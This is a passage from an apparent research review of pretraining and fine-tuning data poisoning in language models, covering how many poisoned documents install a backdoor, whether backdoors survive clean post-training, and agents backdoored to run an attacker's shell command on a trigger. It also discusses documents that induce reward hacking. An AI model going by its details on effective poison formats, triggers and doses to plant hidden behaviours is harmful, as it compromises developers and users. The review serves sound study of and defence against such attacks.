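The group warns that many other functions would fit the same range as these formulas, that adding or removing a few data points could change the equation, and that the result depends heavily on which operations the search may use. Some of the formulas' predictions also disagree with the group's own experiments. The Llama formula can never exceed 86%, yet one Llama model fine-tuned with 100 poisoned samples among 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests. The GPT-3.5-turbo formula reaches 80% at 32 poisoned samples among 1,000 and at 37 among 100,000, but the runs needed 50 to 90. Rounding could explain this gap, since using 0.94 instead of 0.9 would raise those figures to 54 and 63. The formulas are useful for showing how weakly the ASR depends on n, but not for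 predicting how much poison a particular attack needs.

### Why dilution might matter so little

Nobody has established why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. One plausible explanation is that clean data seldom contradict what the model learned about a rare trigger. Training adjusts a model's parameters to predict the text it is given, so a document without the trigger does not directly push the model to change what it predicts after the trigger. A model could then train on billions of clean tokens without unlearning the association.

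This is conjecture, but the fine-tuning design is consistent with it. The group increased the number of harmless instructions a hundredfold, but none of these contained the trigger. The refusals of harmful requests came closest to contrary evidence, and there were always as many of them as poisoned samples. The experiment therefore shows that irrelevant text dilutes poison very little. One could test the explanation by adding clean documents in which ordinary text follows the trigger. If the explanation is right, the number of poisoned documents needed should rise with the number of these clean documents.

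General damage to a model does seem to depend on the poisoned share of its training data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) pretrained OLMo-style models on corpora with larger doses of poison and no trigger, then measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity followed a power law, Cε^a, where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a are fitted constants that change with model size and training time. This fits the conjecture, because without a trigger to separate them, poison and clean text compete over the same predictions.

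A planted preference, which also has no trigger, is harder to classify. Graf and colleagues found that in their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the shift towards the favoured product before SFT grew from 3.0 points at a poisoning rate of 0.001% to 9.5 at 0.01% and 18.6 at 0.1%. Because the corpus size was fixed, the amount of poison rose along with the rate. Comparing models of different sizes helps to separate the two. At 0.001%, the model with 1.3 billion parameters shifted by 11.2 points. Its corpus was twenty times larger, so it held about 520,000 poisoned tokens instead of 26,000. The smallest model shifted by a similar 9.5 points when it saw 260,000. In these few results, the preference also tracks the amount of poison better than the rate. However, it grows gradually with no sign of a threshold, and the difference in model size could account for part of the pattern.

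The other explanation, which Souly and colleagues offer, is that larger models learn from fewer examples. Their results give it some support, since the smallest model learned the backdoor last when there were 250 poisoned documents. But it can't be the full explanation, because the number of documents needed also stayed the same when they kept the model fixed and changed only the corpus.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026), a theoretical paper, proposes a third mechanism. It analyses a classifier small enough to solve exactly, a single artificial neuron trained to separate two clusters of random points, some of which carry a trigger and the wrong label. If the neuron can only draw a straight boundary, the required trigger strength grows as π^(−1/2), where π is the poisoned share of one cluster, so cutting π to a hundredth requires a trigger ten times as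 strong. If the neuron can also learn a new feature that detects the trigger, the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4), and the same cut requires a trigger about three times as strong.

Seddik and Seddik describe this as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant count, and their experiments on small image datasets show the same advantage for networks that learn features. The result explains why poisoning might be easier than older theory predicts, but it does not explain a constant count. In their model, the required strength still rises as the share falls, and the analysis assumes unlimited data, so it does not include the number of poisoned examples.

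Clean data may sometimes even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning*, a 2026 paper, describes fine-tuning experiments in which diluting the poison with clean data strengthened its effect. In a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, the planted trait appeared at a rate of 0% when the training data were all poison. When the mix also included clean text written by the original model, the highest rate in each run was between 88% and 98%. Using only general instruction data as the clean data left the rate at 0%. Dilution may have helped partly because the experiments used a constant learning rate at which training on mostly poisoned data was close to unstable. It is unclear whether anything similar happens in pretraining, where clean text always vastly outweighs the poison.

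### Harder behaviours need more poison

The count is nearly constant, but it is not 250 for every backdoor. In 2026 two groups tested more demanding behaviours, and both needed much more poisoned data.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to act as an agent that also sends the user's credentials to an attacker when the date meets a certain condition. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of benign ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the model made the malicious call on at least 90% of triggered requests. As in the earlier work, success was predicted by the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But the backdoor never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and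 it became common only from about 1,000.

Near that boundary, results depended heavily on the random seed. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their seed ended with an ASR anywhere from 23% to 99.7%, although their training losses were almost identical. Thresholds estimated from a few runs are therefore only approximate, including the 250-document figure, since Souly's group ran each configuration three times.

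The benign examples did help keep the backdoor hidden. Among backdoored models trained on at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 made the malicious call on at most 2% of untriggered requests, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones. This problem hardly arises in pretraining, where the attacker's documents are always a tiny minority.

The evidence on harder behaviours in pretraining comes from Hu and colleagues, who tried to make a command-line agent run an attacker's command. In a side experiment, they trained a few models on Chinchilla-optimal corpora with small fixed numbers of poisoned documents. With 250 documents, no model showed the behaviour on any prompt after post-training, even with 32 attempts per prompt. But those documents were short and totalled only about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the dose in Souly's experiments. Hu's dose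 of 2,500 documents, about 500,000 tokens, is a fairer comparison. At that dose, the backdoor fired on at most 0.2% of prompts after any post-training stage in the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, and on 1.4% at the end of post-training in the 4-billion-parameter model.

With 50,000 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the share of prompts on which the finished agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. If the number of documents needed were constant across model sizes, these shares should be similar. The differences are only weak evidence against a constant number, because Hu and colleagues trained each of these models once, and three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model at a higher dose ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%. A low final score could also mean either that the backdoor never installed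 or that it installed and then faded, and the published scores can't distinguish the two. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0% at the end of pretraining, but it had not yet learned the chat format of the test prompts, and the scores for the two smaller models begin after SFT.

### Larger models and larger corpora

The largest model in Souly's study had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus has up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about 23 times as many, so applying the result to it means extrapolating by about the same factor that separates the smallest and largest of the four models tested. In that corpus, 250 documents would make up about 0.000007% of the tokens. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for more complex behaviours such as backdooring code or bypassing safety guardrails. *Compositional Threat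 Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise cautions that the gibberish result does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

The evidence is also limited in how much text per parameter it covers. None of Souly's models trained from scratch saw more than 40 tokens per parameter, and only the two smallest sizes saw that many. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was trained on more than 100. The half and double corpora tested dilution at a fixed model size, and the count of poisoned documents held across that fourfold range, but a developer who trains far past the Chinchilla-optimal point goes well beyond it.

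## Does a backdoor installed by a few hundred documents outlast clean training?

Nobody has shown that such a backdoor outlasts clean training. Souly and colleagues did no post-training on the models they poisoned with 250 or 500 documents, so it is unknown whether their gibberish backdoor would still work in a finished assistant. They tested survival in smaller experiments with other backdoors, where clean training weakened the backdoor every time and sometimes almost removed it. But some differences between these experiments and real post-training make removal look easier than it would be for a developer.

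### More pretraining on clean text

The first test used the backdoor that makes Pythia switch from English to German. The group mixed poison into the training batches in three different ways until the ASR, counting each sampled continuation once, was close to 100%. It then continued pretraining on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more batches.

The ASR fell slowly under all three mixtures, but at different speeds. One backdoor faded faster than another at first, yet had the higher ASR after 3,000 batches. With only three cases, the group makes no claim about which kind of mixture produces the longest-lasting backdoor. The result does suggest that a high ASR just after poisoning is a poor guide to whether a backdoor will survive, because backdoors that looked equally strong at that point later faded differently.

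In a second run, Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia near the end of its training with five batches made up entirely of poison, then trained it on clean text for the remaining 995 batches. The attack success rate (ASR) declined roughly logarithmically, so it would fall about as much between the 10th and 100th clean batches as between the 100th and 1,000th. They call the result "a somewhat successful attack".

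Training on clean text also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to strings that only resembled the trigger. Near-trigger accuracy quickly recovered to almost 100% during the clean batches. The group points out that this helps an attacker whose poison comes early in training, because the backdoor becomes harder to detect.

These tests were short. A Pythia batch holds about 2.1 million tokens, so 1,700 batches come to about 3.6 billion. The three mixtures went into a model halfway through its schedule, with about 72,000 batches to go, so 1,700 batches are only 2.4% of the clean training that would have followed. If the decline stayed logarithmic, the rest of the schedule would remove only about half as much as the first 1,700 batches did. That is a rough guess, because the logarithmic curve comes from the last batches of pretraining,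 where the learning rate is lowest and each clean batch changes the model least.

The second run also used far more than a few hundred poisoned documents. Its five full batches held 5,120 poisoned sequences, about twenty times 250.

The main gibberish runs offer some indirect evidence at the smaller dose of 250 documents. These were scattered through the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion training tokens, so it trained on about a billion tokens of clean text between one poisoned document and the next. The backdoor still formed, so a billion clean tokens do not erase the effect of each document. But none of these models had a long clean stretch after its last poisoned document. With random placement, that stretch would average only about a billion tokens in the largest model. It would be far longer in a pipeline like Olmo 3's if the attacker had no documents in midtraining or the phase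 after it.

### Simulated alignment

In post-training, unlike further pretraining, the developer teaches the model particular behaviours. To imitate this with a simpler task, Souly and colleagues treated answering in German as a stand-in for answering harmful requests. They prepared 2,000 corrective examples in which a user asks a question in German and the assistant replies in English, just as safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals.

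They first tried this on two copies of GPT-3.5-turbo backdoored by fine-tuning, one with 90 poisoned examples among 10,000 and the other with 180. Fine-tuning on 100 corrective examples, about as many as the poisoned ones, removed most of the backdoor's effect, bringing the ASR below 30%. The ASR did not reach zero even with up to 1,000 corrective examples.

They then tried the corrective training on the poisoned Pythia model. Since Pythia is a base model, they first fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers, and then on the corrective examples. The ASR fell almost to zero, with or without the Alpaca step. They conclude that SFT may be effective against backdoors, which agrees with *Sleeper Agents*.

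The main problem with this test is that the group knew what it was trying to remove. The backdoor only made the model answer in German, and the corrective examples taught it not to. A developer who does not know about a backdoor cannot write examples against it. The test is still fairly realistic for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because developers do train models to refuse harmful requests. It is much less realistic for one that produces gibberish, because ordinary examples of good answers do not contradict what the model learned about the trigger.

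Real post-training also uses far more data than the simulation. The simulation used at most 2,000 corrective examples, whereas Hu and colleagues trained their agents on about 144,000 SFT examples for five epochs. Real post-training is much less targeted, however, and this experiment can't show which difference matters more.

The group fine-tuned Pythia with LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. It suspects that OpenAI's fine-tuning service does something similar. If so, the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo occupied relatively few weights, and more fine-tuning of the same kind may have overwritten it easily. Pretraining can change every weight, so the GPT-3.5-turbo result may make a pretraining backdoor look easier to remove than it is.

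The Pythia result is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because the poison could change all the weights and 250 small LoRA updates were still enough to suppress the behaviour. However, the group planted that backdoor in a short burst of concentrated poison, and a backdoor that builds up over a whole pretraining run might respond differently.

### Clean fine-tuning that is not aimed at the backdoor

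Another of the group's experiments comes closer to what an unsuspecting developer would do. In one version of their Llama fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples, which taught the model to comply with harmful requests, at the start of the data, together with the matching refusals. Only harmless instructions came afterwards. These had nothing to do with harmful requests or the trigger, yet after 100,000 of them the ASR was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. (At the stated batch size of 32, this is about 3,100 updates. The paper's figure of 32,000 steps looks like a slip.)

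A smaller amount of harmless data removed less of the backdoor. Twenty poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning left some trace of it, but the same twenty at the end installed no backdoor. With 100 or more poisoned examples, placing them at the end worked well, while placing them at the start remained mostly ineffective. Scattering them evenly through the data worked best. When the learning rate fell steadily during fine-tuning, poisoned examples at the end failed too, because the updates had become very small by then.

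So clean training can remove a backdoor without targeting it. But the Llama model had learned to refuse harmful requests before it was poisoned, so harmless fine-tuning may only have restored that older, more thoroughly trained behaviour. A model poisoned during pretraining has no earlier refusal training to return to, which could make its backdoor more durable, but this experiment can't test that.

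Two 2026 papers also tested clean training on backdoors planted after pretraining, and they disagree about how completely it removes them. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the SFT data produced an ASR above 90%. After DPO on clean preference data, a reward model (a model that predicts how people would rate a response) gave similar scores to responses with and without the trigger, and the paper concludes that clean DPO deactivates the backdoor. The similar scores are good evidence that the backdoor no longer fires on most prompts, but it could still fire on a few.

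*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* found that more of the backdoor survived. The researchers kept training a backdoored 7-billion-parameter agent on benign SFT data after the main SFT stage. The attack success rate, measured on 100 triggered prompts with one attempt each, fell further, but more training on the same data did not eliminate the backdoor. Runs on fresh data used a different number of updates, so they can't show whether new examples remove the backdoor better than repeated ones.

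Neither paper poisoned the pretraining data. Both Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues did, and DPO had much less effect in their experiments. That DPO removed a backdoor planted during SFT therefore doesn't show that it will remove one planted during pretraining.

### What the study claims, and how others report it

Souly and colleagues state that they did not assess whether backdoors are likely to persist through realistic post-training, and they write in their ethics statement that they have not demonstrated a successful end-to-end attack. But in an appendix on related work, they cite the simulated alignment as evidence that their pretraining attacks "do not persist through post-training". That claim is too strong, because the simulation tested one backdoor against examples designed to counter it.

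Hu and colleagues nevertheless cite Souly's paper in October 2026, alongside the one by Zhang and colleagues, as showing that poisoned behaviours survive SFT and DPO. Zhang's paper shows this for most of its attacks, but Souly's paper contains no such result. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both Souly's paper and Hu's, so the sentence most likely merges two findings by accident. Elsewhere, Hu's group correctly cites Souly's paper for the small number of poisoned samples needed to install a backdoor.

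*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a paper on backdoors in fine-tuning, credits Souly's group with the finding that installing a backdoor takes a near-constant number of poisoned documents, and Zhang's group with the finding that backdoors can survive post-training. It lists jailbreaking among the behaviours that can survive, but Zhang's jailbreak backdoor did not work after post-training.

Most people will have read about this result in a shorter account, such as The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*. The article describes the pretraining runs accurately and notes that the gibberish backdoor poses little danger. It omits the experiments in which clean training weakened a backdoor, and it mentions only in its last sentence that an attacker's changes must also survive the defences that come after training.

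The article emphasizes the same points as the researchers' own publicity. Anthropic mentions the experiments on the order of the poisoned data and on fine-tuning, but not the decay or the simulated alignment, though it lists resistance to post-training as a challenge that attackers still face. In a short notice published through their Oxford research group, Souly and colleagues say that 250 documents can produce a backdoor regardless of model size, and they do not mention post-training. None of these summaries is false, but a reader who knows language models only as chatbots could easily conclude that 250 web pages are enough to backdoor a chatbot, which nobody has tested.

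### Is the dose large enough to survive?

The best available guide is how the same kind of backdoor fared in the models that Zhang and colleagues did put through SFT and DPO. The table compares their two lowest doses with the three that Souly and colleagues used.

| Poisoned tokens | Documents | Format | Clean post-training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 330 to 500 | Chat transcripts | SFT and DPO | No clear effect |
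| 168,000 | 100 | Plain documents | None | Not installed |
| 420,000 | 250 | Plain documents | None | Installed |
| 840,000 | 500 | Plain documents | None | Installed |
| 1 million | about 3,000 to 5,000 | Chat transcripts | SFT and DPO | Installed and survived |

Measured in tokens, 250 documents fall between the dose that had no clear effect after post-training and the higher dose whose backdoor survived it, while 500 documents come close to the higher dose. If persistence depends on token count, a backdoor from 500 documents could plausibly survive the same SFT and DPO, but there is no good basis for guessing whether one from 250 would.

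The dose that survived in Zhang's study had at least six times as many documents as Souly's largest. The number of documents could affect survival, because a model may retain an association better after learning it from thousands of separate updates than from a few hundred. Nobody has tested whether it does.

The poison also differs in format. In Zhang's transcripts, the gibberish is the assistant's reply, much as it would be in a deployed chatbot, whereas in Souly's documents it follows the trigger directly in running text. A chat template puts markup between the user's message and the reply, so a backdoor learned from running text would have to carry over to that format. Some transfer is clearly possible, because Zhang's backdoor worked in a chat format that appeared nowhere in the poison, but that poison at least consisted of conversations.

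Zhang's largest model also had less pretraining per parameter than Souly's models, which Souly's group gives as one reason to regard the earlier evidence on survival as inconclusive. Zhang's post-training was light, so a backdoor that survived it might not survive commercial post-training.

No study published by early October 2026 appears to have taken a model with a working backdoor from a few hundred documents through full post-training. Hu and colleagues came closest, with five runs that each used 250 poisoned documents. After clean SFT, DPO or GRPO, their agents never ran the attacker's command, even with 32 attempts per prompt. But their dose was much smaller in tokens, and they published no pre-SFT scores for these models, so the models may never have learned the backdoor.

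## Can a pretraining backdoor reach the actions of a finished agent?

A pretraining backdoor can reach a finished agent's actions, at least in small models and with far more than 250 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on it, and turned them into command-line agents with clean SFT, DPO and GRPO. The finished agent wrote the attacker's command in about half of its responses to triggered requests in the strongest configuration, and almost never in the weakest.

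An agent is a language model that acts through tools, in this case by writing shell commands that a computer runs. A backdoor that produces gibberish only makes an assistant useless, but one that produces a malicious command can give the attacker control of the user's machine. Other researchers had already planted backdoors in agents, but they assumed the attacker could intervene after pretraining. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), for example, covers attackers who poison an agent's fine-tuning data, supply a model whose weights already contain the backdoor, or tamper with the environment where a developer collects training examples. In the new study, the attacker can only add text to the pretraining corpus.

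### Building and testing the agents

The group trained models from scratch with the architecture of Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family, at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public corpus of filtered web text. Up to 100 million of those tokens were poison. The group wrote the poison in two ways, used two kinds of trigger, and trained each combination three times at each model size with different random seeds. This gave 36 poisoned models at the main dose, plus one clean model of each size.

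The main SFT dataset was half terminal-use data and half general instruction data, supplemented by a smaller set of safe responses. The model then went through DPO on about 9,400 pairs of safe and unsafe responses, and finally GRPO on 200 shell tasks.

To test the finished agents, the group had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write about 1,000 user requests for each trigger, on topics and in styles that did not appear in the poison. The agent answered each request 32 times. An answer counted as a success if it contained the attacker's command in a form a shell could run, so mentioning the attacker's address was not enough. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked a sample of the successful answers and judged that the command would have run as written in 98.5% of them for one trigger and 93.7% for the other.

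The group did not execute the commands, so its success rates measure only what the agent wrote. The abstract gives a success rate of roughly 92% without stating that this is a Pass@32 figure. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains both points in *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026) and adds that the experiment does not show that commercial agents contain such backdoors.

### Two kinds of poison and two kinds of trigger

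One kind of poison demonstrates the behaviour. Each document is an invented chat in which the trigger appears and the assistant responds with the command, similar to the poison that Zhang and colleagues used. The other kind, which Hu and colleagues call declaration-based, is ordinary prose that presents the link between the trigger and the command as a fact. The model has to learn this fact and later act on it in a chat, without ever having seen an assistant do so.

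A rare-string trigger would almost never occur by accident, so the attacker has to get it in front of the agent, for instance in a ticket or log file that the agent reads during an unrelated task. The ordinary trigger is a common word that appears in users' own file paths, so users set off the backdoor themselves when they ask for help with those files, and the attacker does not have to do anything after pretraining.

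These are the results for the finished 4-billion-parameter agents, averaged over three runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

| Poison | Trigger | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Ordinary | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Prose | Rare string | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |
| Demonstration | Ordinary | 3.2% (1.4–5.9) | 0.1% (0.1–0.3) |
| Demonstration | Rare string | 0.0% (0.0–0.1) | 0.0% (0.0–0.0) |

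Prose poison worked far better than demonstrations for both triggers. No run with demonstrations got above 6%, at any size or stage. This is surprising because the chat transcripts Zhang and colleagues used as poison made models produce gibberish almost every time, but an exact command is much harder to learn than random characters.

The ordinary trigger also did far better than the rare string (92.7% against 10.5%), but the group did not test the two under equal conditions. All the requests for the ordinary trigger asked for help setting something up, and running a script is a natural response to that. The requests for the rare string were unrelated tasks, such as searching files or reading logs, and deliberately excluded anything that involved downloading or installing. An agent with the ordinary trigger therefore only had to choose the attacker's command over another way of doing what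 the user wanted, while an agent with the rare string had to abandon the user's task. This probably explains some of the gap, and testing the rare string in setup requests would show how much.

The position of the rare string made little difference. For the 4-billion-parameter agent, Pass@32 was 12.5% when the group inserted the string at a random point in the request and 10.5% when they inserted it in a block of surrounding context.

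The ordinary trigger also worked on file paths that were not in the poisoned documents. After SFT, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 92.0% of requests with new paths and 92.2% of requests with paths from those documents. The model had learned to respond to the word in the path rather than just memorising a list of paths.

### Does the backdoor stay hidden?

The clean models never produced the command, at any size or stage or with any test prompt. This is expected, since the command contains an address that a model could learn only from the poison. Unlike a preference for one product over another, the planted behaviour has a natural rate of zero, so even a low success rate is evidence that the poison had an effect.

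The poisoned agents also rarely produced the command without a trigger. On 300 shell tasks without one, none of them produced it after any stage of post-training. In a stricter check for the rare string, the group gave the agents the same requests with the string removed or replaced by a harmless identifier. At most 0.06% of responses contained the command, and at most 1.0% of requests led to it at least once in 32 responses. These rates matter only for the weakest backdoors, such as the one in the 0.6-billion-parameter agents with the rare string, which had a Pass@32 of only 2.1%.

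The detailed results don't include an equivalent check for the ordinary trigger, such as the same setup requests with a different word in the path. Without it, we can't tell whether the agents respond only to the word or sometimes to any request to set up software from a script. The 300 ordinary tasks don't settle this because they were general shell tasks. Souly and colleagues' near-trigger accuracy would be a suitable measure.

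The poisoned base models scored about the same as the clean ones on standard multiple-choice benchmarks, and the poisoned agents matched the clean agents on shell tasks after every stage. A developer who looked only at these scores would have no reason to suspect anything. However, even the clean models were weak, and they scored close to chance on WinoGrande, one of the benchmarks, which tests common-sense reasoning about pronouns.

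### Stage by stage

The next table shows results for the prose poison over the course of training. Each figure is the average Pass@32 over three runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

| Trigger | After | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | Pretraining | 0.4% (0.1–1.0) | 1.1% (0.2–2.9) | 0.4% (0.2–0.7) |
| Rare string | SFT | 3.1% (0.0–6.6) | 6.8% (0.4–16.0) | 13.1% (5.6–22.5) |
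| Rare string | DPO | 3.9% (0.0–8.4) | 6.9% (0.3–16.5) | 13.8% (6.9–24.2) |
| Rare string | GRPO | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |
| Ordinary | Pretraining | 8.0% (3.0–11.7) | 2.9% (1.8–4.8) | 30.2% (1.3–85.0) |
| Ordinary | SFT | 14.2% (0.2–26.7) | 55.9% (29.2–86.8) | 92.0% (83.8–97.7) |
| Ordinary | DPO | 15.4% (0.3–29.3) | 56.0% (29.6–85.4) | 91.3% (82.5–97.1) |
| Ordinary | GRPO | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) |

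With both triggers and at every size, the average is higher after SFT than after pretraining, although the SFT data contained no poison. This is partly because the base models hadn't learned the chat format of the test requests. They also couldn't yet answer a request with a shell command, and scored about zero on ordinary shell tasks. SFT taught both skills, and what the models had learned about the trigger could then affect their answers.

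The base-model scores are therefore a poor guide to what the finished agent will do. Of the three 4-billion-parameter models with the ordinary trigger, one scored 85% after pretraining, and the other two scored about 1% and 4%. After SFT, all three scored above 83%. A developer who tested the two low-scoring base models this way might have concluded they were safe.

SFT does not always strengthen the backdoor. Among the 0.6-billion-parameter models with the ordinary trigger, every run scored at least 3.0% after pretraining. Clean SFT raised the average score, but it cut one run's score to 0.2%, removing nearly all of what the test could detect.

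DPO changed almost nothing, which isn't surprising. It ran for about 220 updates, compared with about 11,000 in SFT, and its learning rate was one-fortieth of SFT's. Its data covered the safety of conversational answers, not shell commands.

GRPO is a better test because it changed the agents a great deal, raising their accuracy on shell tasks well above the level after SFT. The backdoor mostly survived, but GRPO weakened it in five of the six combinations of trigger and model size. With the rare string, the average Pass@32 fell by about a quarter at 4 billion parameters and by more than 40% at the two smaller sizes. With the ordinary trigger, it fell only slightly at the smaller sizes and rose a little at 4 billion parameters. Most of these changes are small compared with the differences between runs, but nearly all of them are decreases.

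GRPO probably did not remove more of the backdoor because it only adjusts what the model does in its own attempts at the training tasks. None of the 200 tasks contained the trigger, so the agent almost never wrote the attacker's command during training, and the scoring program had almost no chance to penalise it. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model also limited the change. GRPO can still weaken a backdoor as a side effect of changing how the model writes commands in general. This stage ran for only about 60 batches of 32 tasks, so its results are weak evidence of what a much longer run would do.

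### A belief or a habit?

Hu and colleagues suggest that poisoned demonstrations teach the model a response pattern, a way of answering a certain kind of message, while poisoned prose teaches it what they call a belief, that the trigger goes with the command. Clean SFT can easily overwrite the response pattern because it contains many examples of how to answer similar messages. It also teaches the model how to behave in a chat, but it never corrects this belief, so the finished agent can draw on it when choosing a command.

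The group offers this as one possible explanation and did not test it directly. Its figures give the first half little support. If SFT had overwritten a habit, the models trained on demonstrations should have shown the behaviour after pretraining and lost it after SFT. But their average Pass@32 after pretraining was at most 0.3% at any size, even though their poison was closer in form to the test prompts than the prose was. In the 4-billion-parameter models with the ordinary trigger, the average rose from 0.0% to 3.3% after SFT. The demonstrations may never have installed the backdoor well. A low score before SFT can't prove this, for the reasons already given, but the published results contain no sign of a strong backdoor that SFT removed.

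The group also used 20 writing styles for one kind of poison and 50 for the other. Variety mattered in a related study, *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which implanted false facts in a finished 70-billion-parameter chat model by fine-tuning it on tens of thousands of invented documents. The facts carried over to other tasks much better when the documents were diverse than when they were paraphrases of a single text.

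Slocum and colleagues' work also gives some support to the idea that a model can act on a fact it has only read about. When they taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it used the wrong temperature in tasks that look nothing like the documents it was trained on, such as writing software for an oven. Only the most absurd facts failed to carry over reliably. But they fine-tuned a model that had already been through post-training and did not train it further, so they did not test whether the facts survive post-training.

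They also set a higher standard for calling something a belief. The model should use the fact in indirectly related tasks, maintain it when challenged or told to question it, and represent it internally much as it represents things it learned normally. Hu's group reported none of these tests. Its agents' success on new file paths shows that they generalise across paths, but a simple association with a word would produce the same result. It would be easy to ask a finished agent about such paths in plain language, without requesting a command. If it described the planted rule, the belief account would be more convincing.

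Even when a model learns from prose descriptions, later training can remove some of the effect. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Nathan Hu (not the Hu of the agent study) and colleagues at Anthropic continued the pretraining of several Claude models on invented documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. The documents contained no examples of the behaviour, but one model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.1% to 7.2%. Realistic post-training then removed the worst effects, such as overwriting the tests that grade the model's code, but left some weaker ones.

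The documents totaled about 150 million tokens, more than the 100 million tokens of poison in the agent study, and they came at the very end of pretraining. The difference in survival may depend on what post-training covers. Anthropic's post-training taught the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, which bears directly on reward hacking, while the agents' post-training never covered the trigger. These experiments were preliminary, and the two studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this.

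### Much smaller doses

The main experiments used 100 million poisoned tokens, or about 500,000 short prose documents. To estimate how much an attacker would need, the group also tested smaller doses of the prose poison, but had the resources for only one run of each.

With the rare string and the full 100-billion-token corpus, the 4-billion-parameter agent had a Pass@32 of 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. The abstract's statement that the attack still works at a poisoning rate of 0.0005% is based on the 1.4%. The rate of roughly 92% in the same sentence comes from the ordinary trigger, although the wording makes the two results look like stronger and weaker versions of the same attack. The group compared the smaller doses with a full-dose run that scored 20.0%. That run was the best of the three with the rare string, which averaged 10.5%, so the comparison exaggerates the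 drop.

The 1.4% rate means the command appeared for 14 of 1,000 requests, and in about 22 of 32,000 individual responses. The same agent never produced it on those requests without the trigger. With the trigger at a random position, the rate was 1.7%. So the 2,500 documents did have an effect on this agent that survived SFT, DPO and GRPO. It is less clear whether a second agent trained the same way would show the same effect, since results differed several-fold between runs even at the full dose. Such noise would also explain why the agent with 2,500 documents scored higher than the one with 50,000.

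The remaining runs used smaller corpora for smaller models, 15 billion tokens for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 40 billion for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, to keep each model Chinchilla-optimal. The table combines them with the runs above. Each figure is the Pass@32 after GRPO, and a dash means the group did not run that combination. The last row for each trigger shows the main experiment, which used 100 billion tokens for every model size, with results averaged over three runs.

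| Trigger | Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Rare string | 2,500 | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| Rare string | 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| Rare string | about 500,000 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary | 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | 2,500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Ordinary | about 500,000 | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |

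The results after post-training don't suggest that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough, but single runs are too noisy to rule it out, as the earlier comparison of the runs with 50,000 documents showed. The poisoning rate doesn't easily explain the 20.8% at 1.7 billion parameters either. In the main experiment, the same model had ten times as many poisoned documents and four times the poisoning rate, yet the best of its three runs scored less than half as high. The run with 50,000 documents may have scored high by chance. Or the shorter corpus may have helped, since the model trained on 40 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, which would mean that the amount of clean text matters. One run isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

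The ordinary trigger was by far the strongest, but the group did not test it with 50,000 documents at any model size, or with 2,500 at 4 billion parameters. Those tests would have been the most informative, because Pass@32 for the largest agent rises from 0.0% with 250 documents to 92.7% with 500,000, and nobody knows where or how steeply it rises in between.

### How close are these agents to real ones?

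The agents had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial coding agents. Hu and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as bad in larger models, because the success rate of the prose poison rose with size for both triggers. The trend is clear with the ordinary trigger, where even the worst 4-billion-parameter run had a higher success rate than the best 1.7-billion-parameter run, but the ranges overlap with the rare string. Three sizes spanning a factor of seven are also weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger, and Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for planted preferences, which faded more in larger models.

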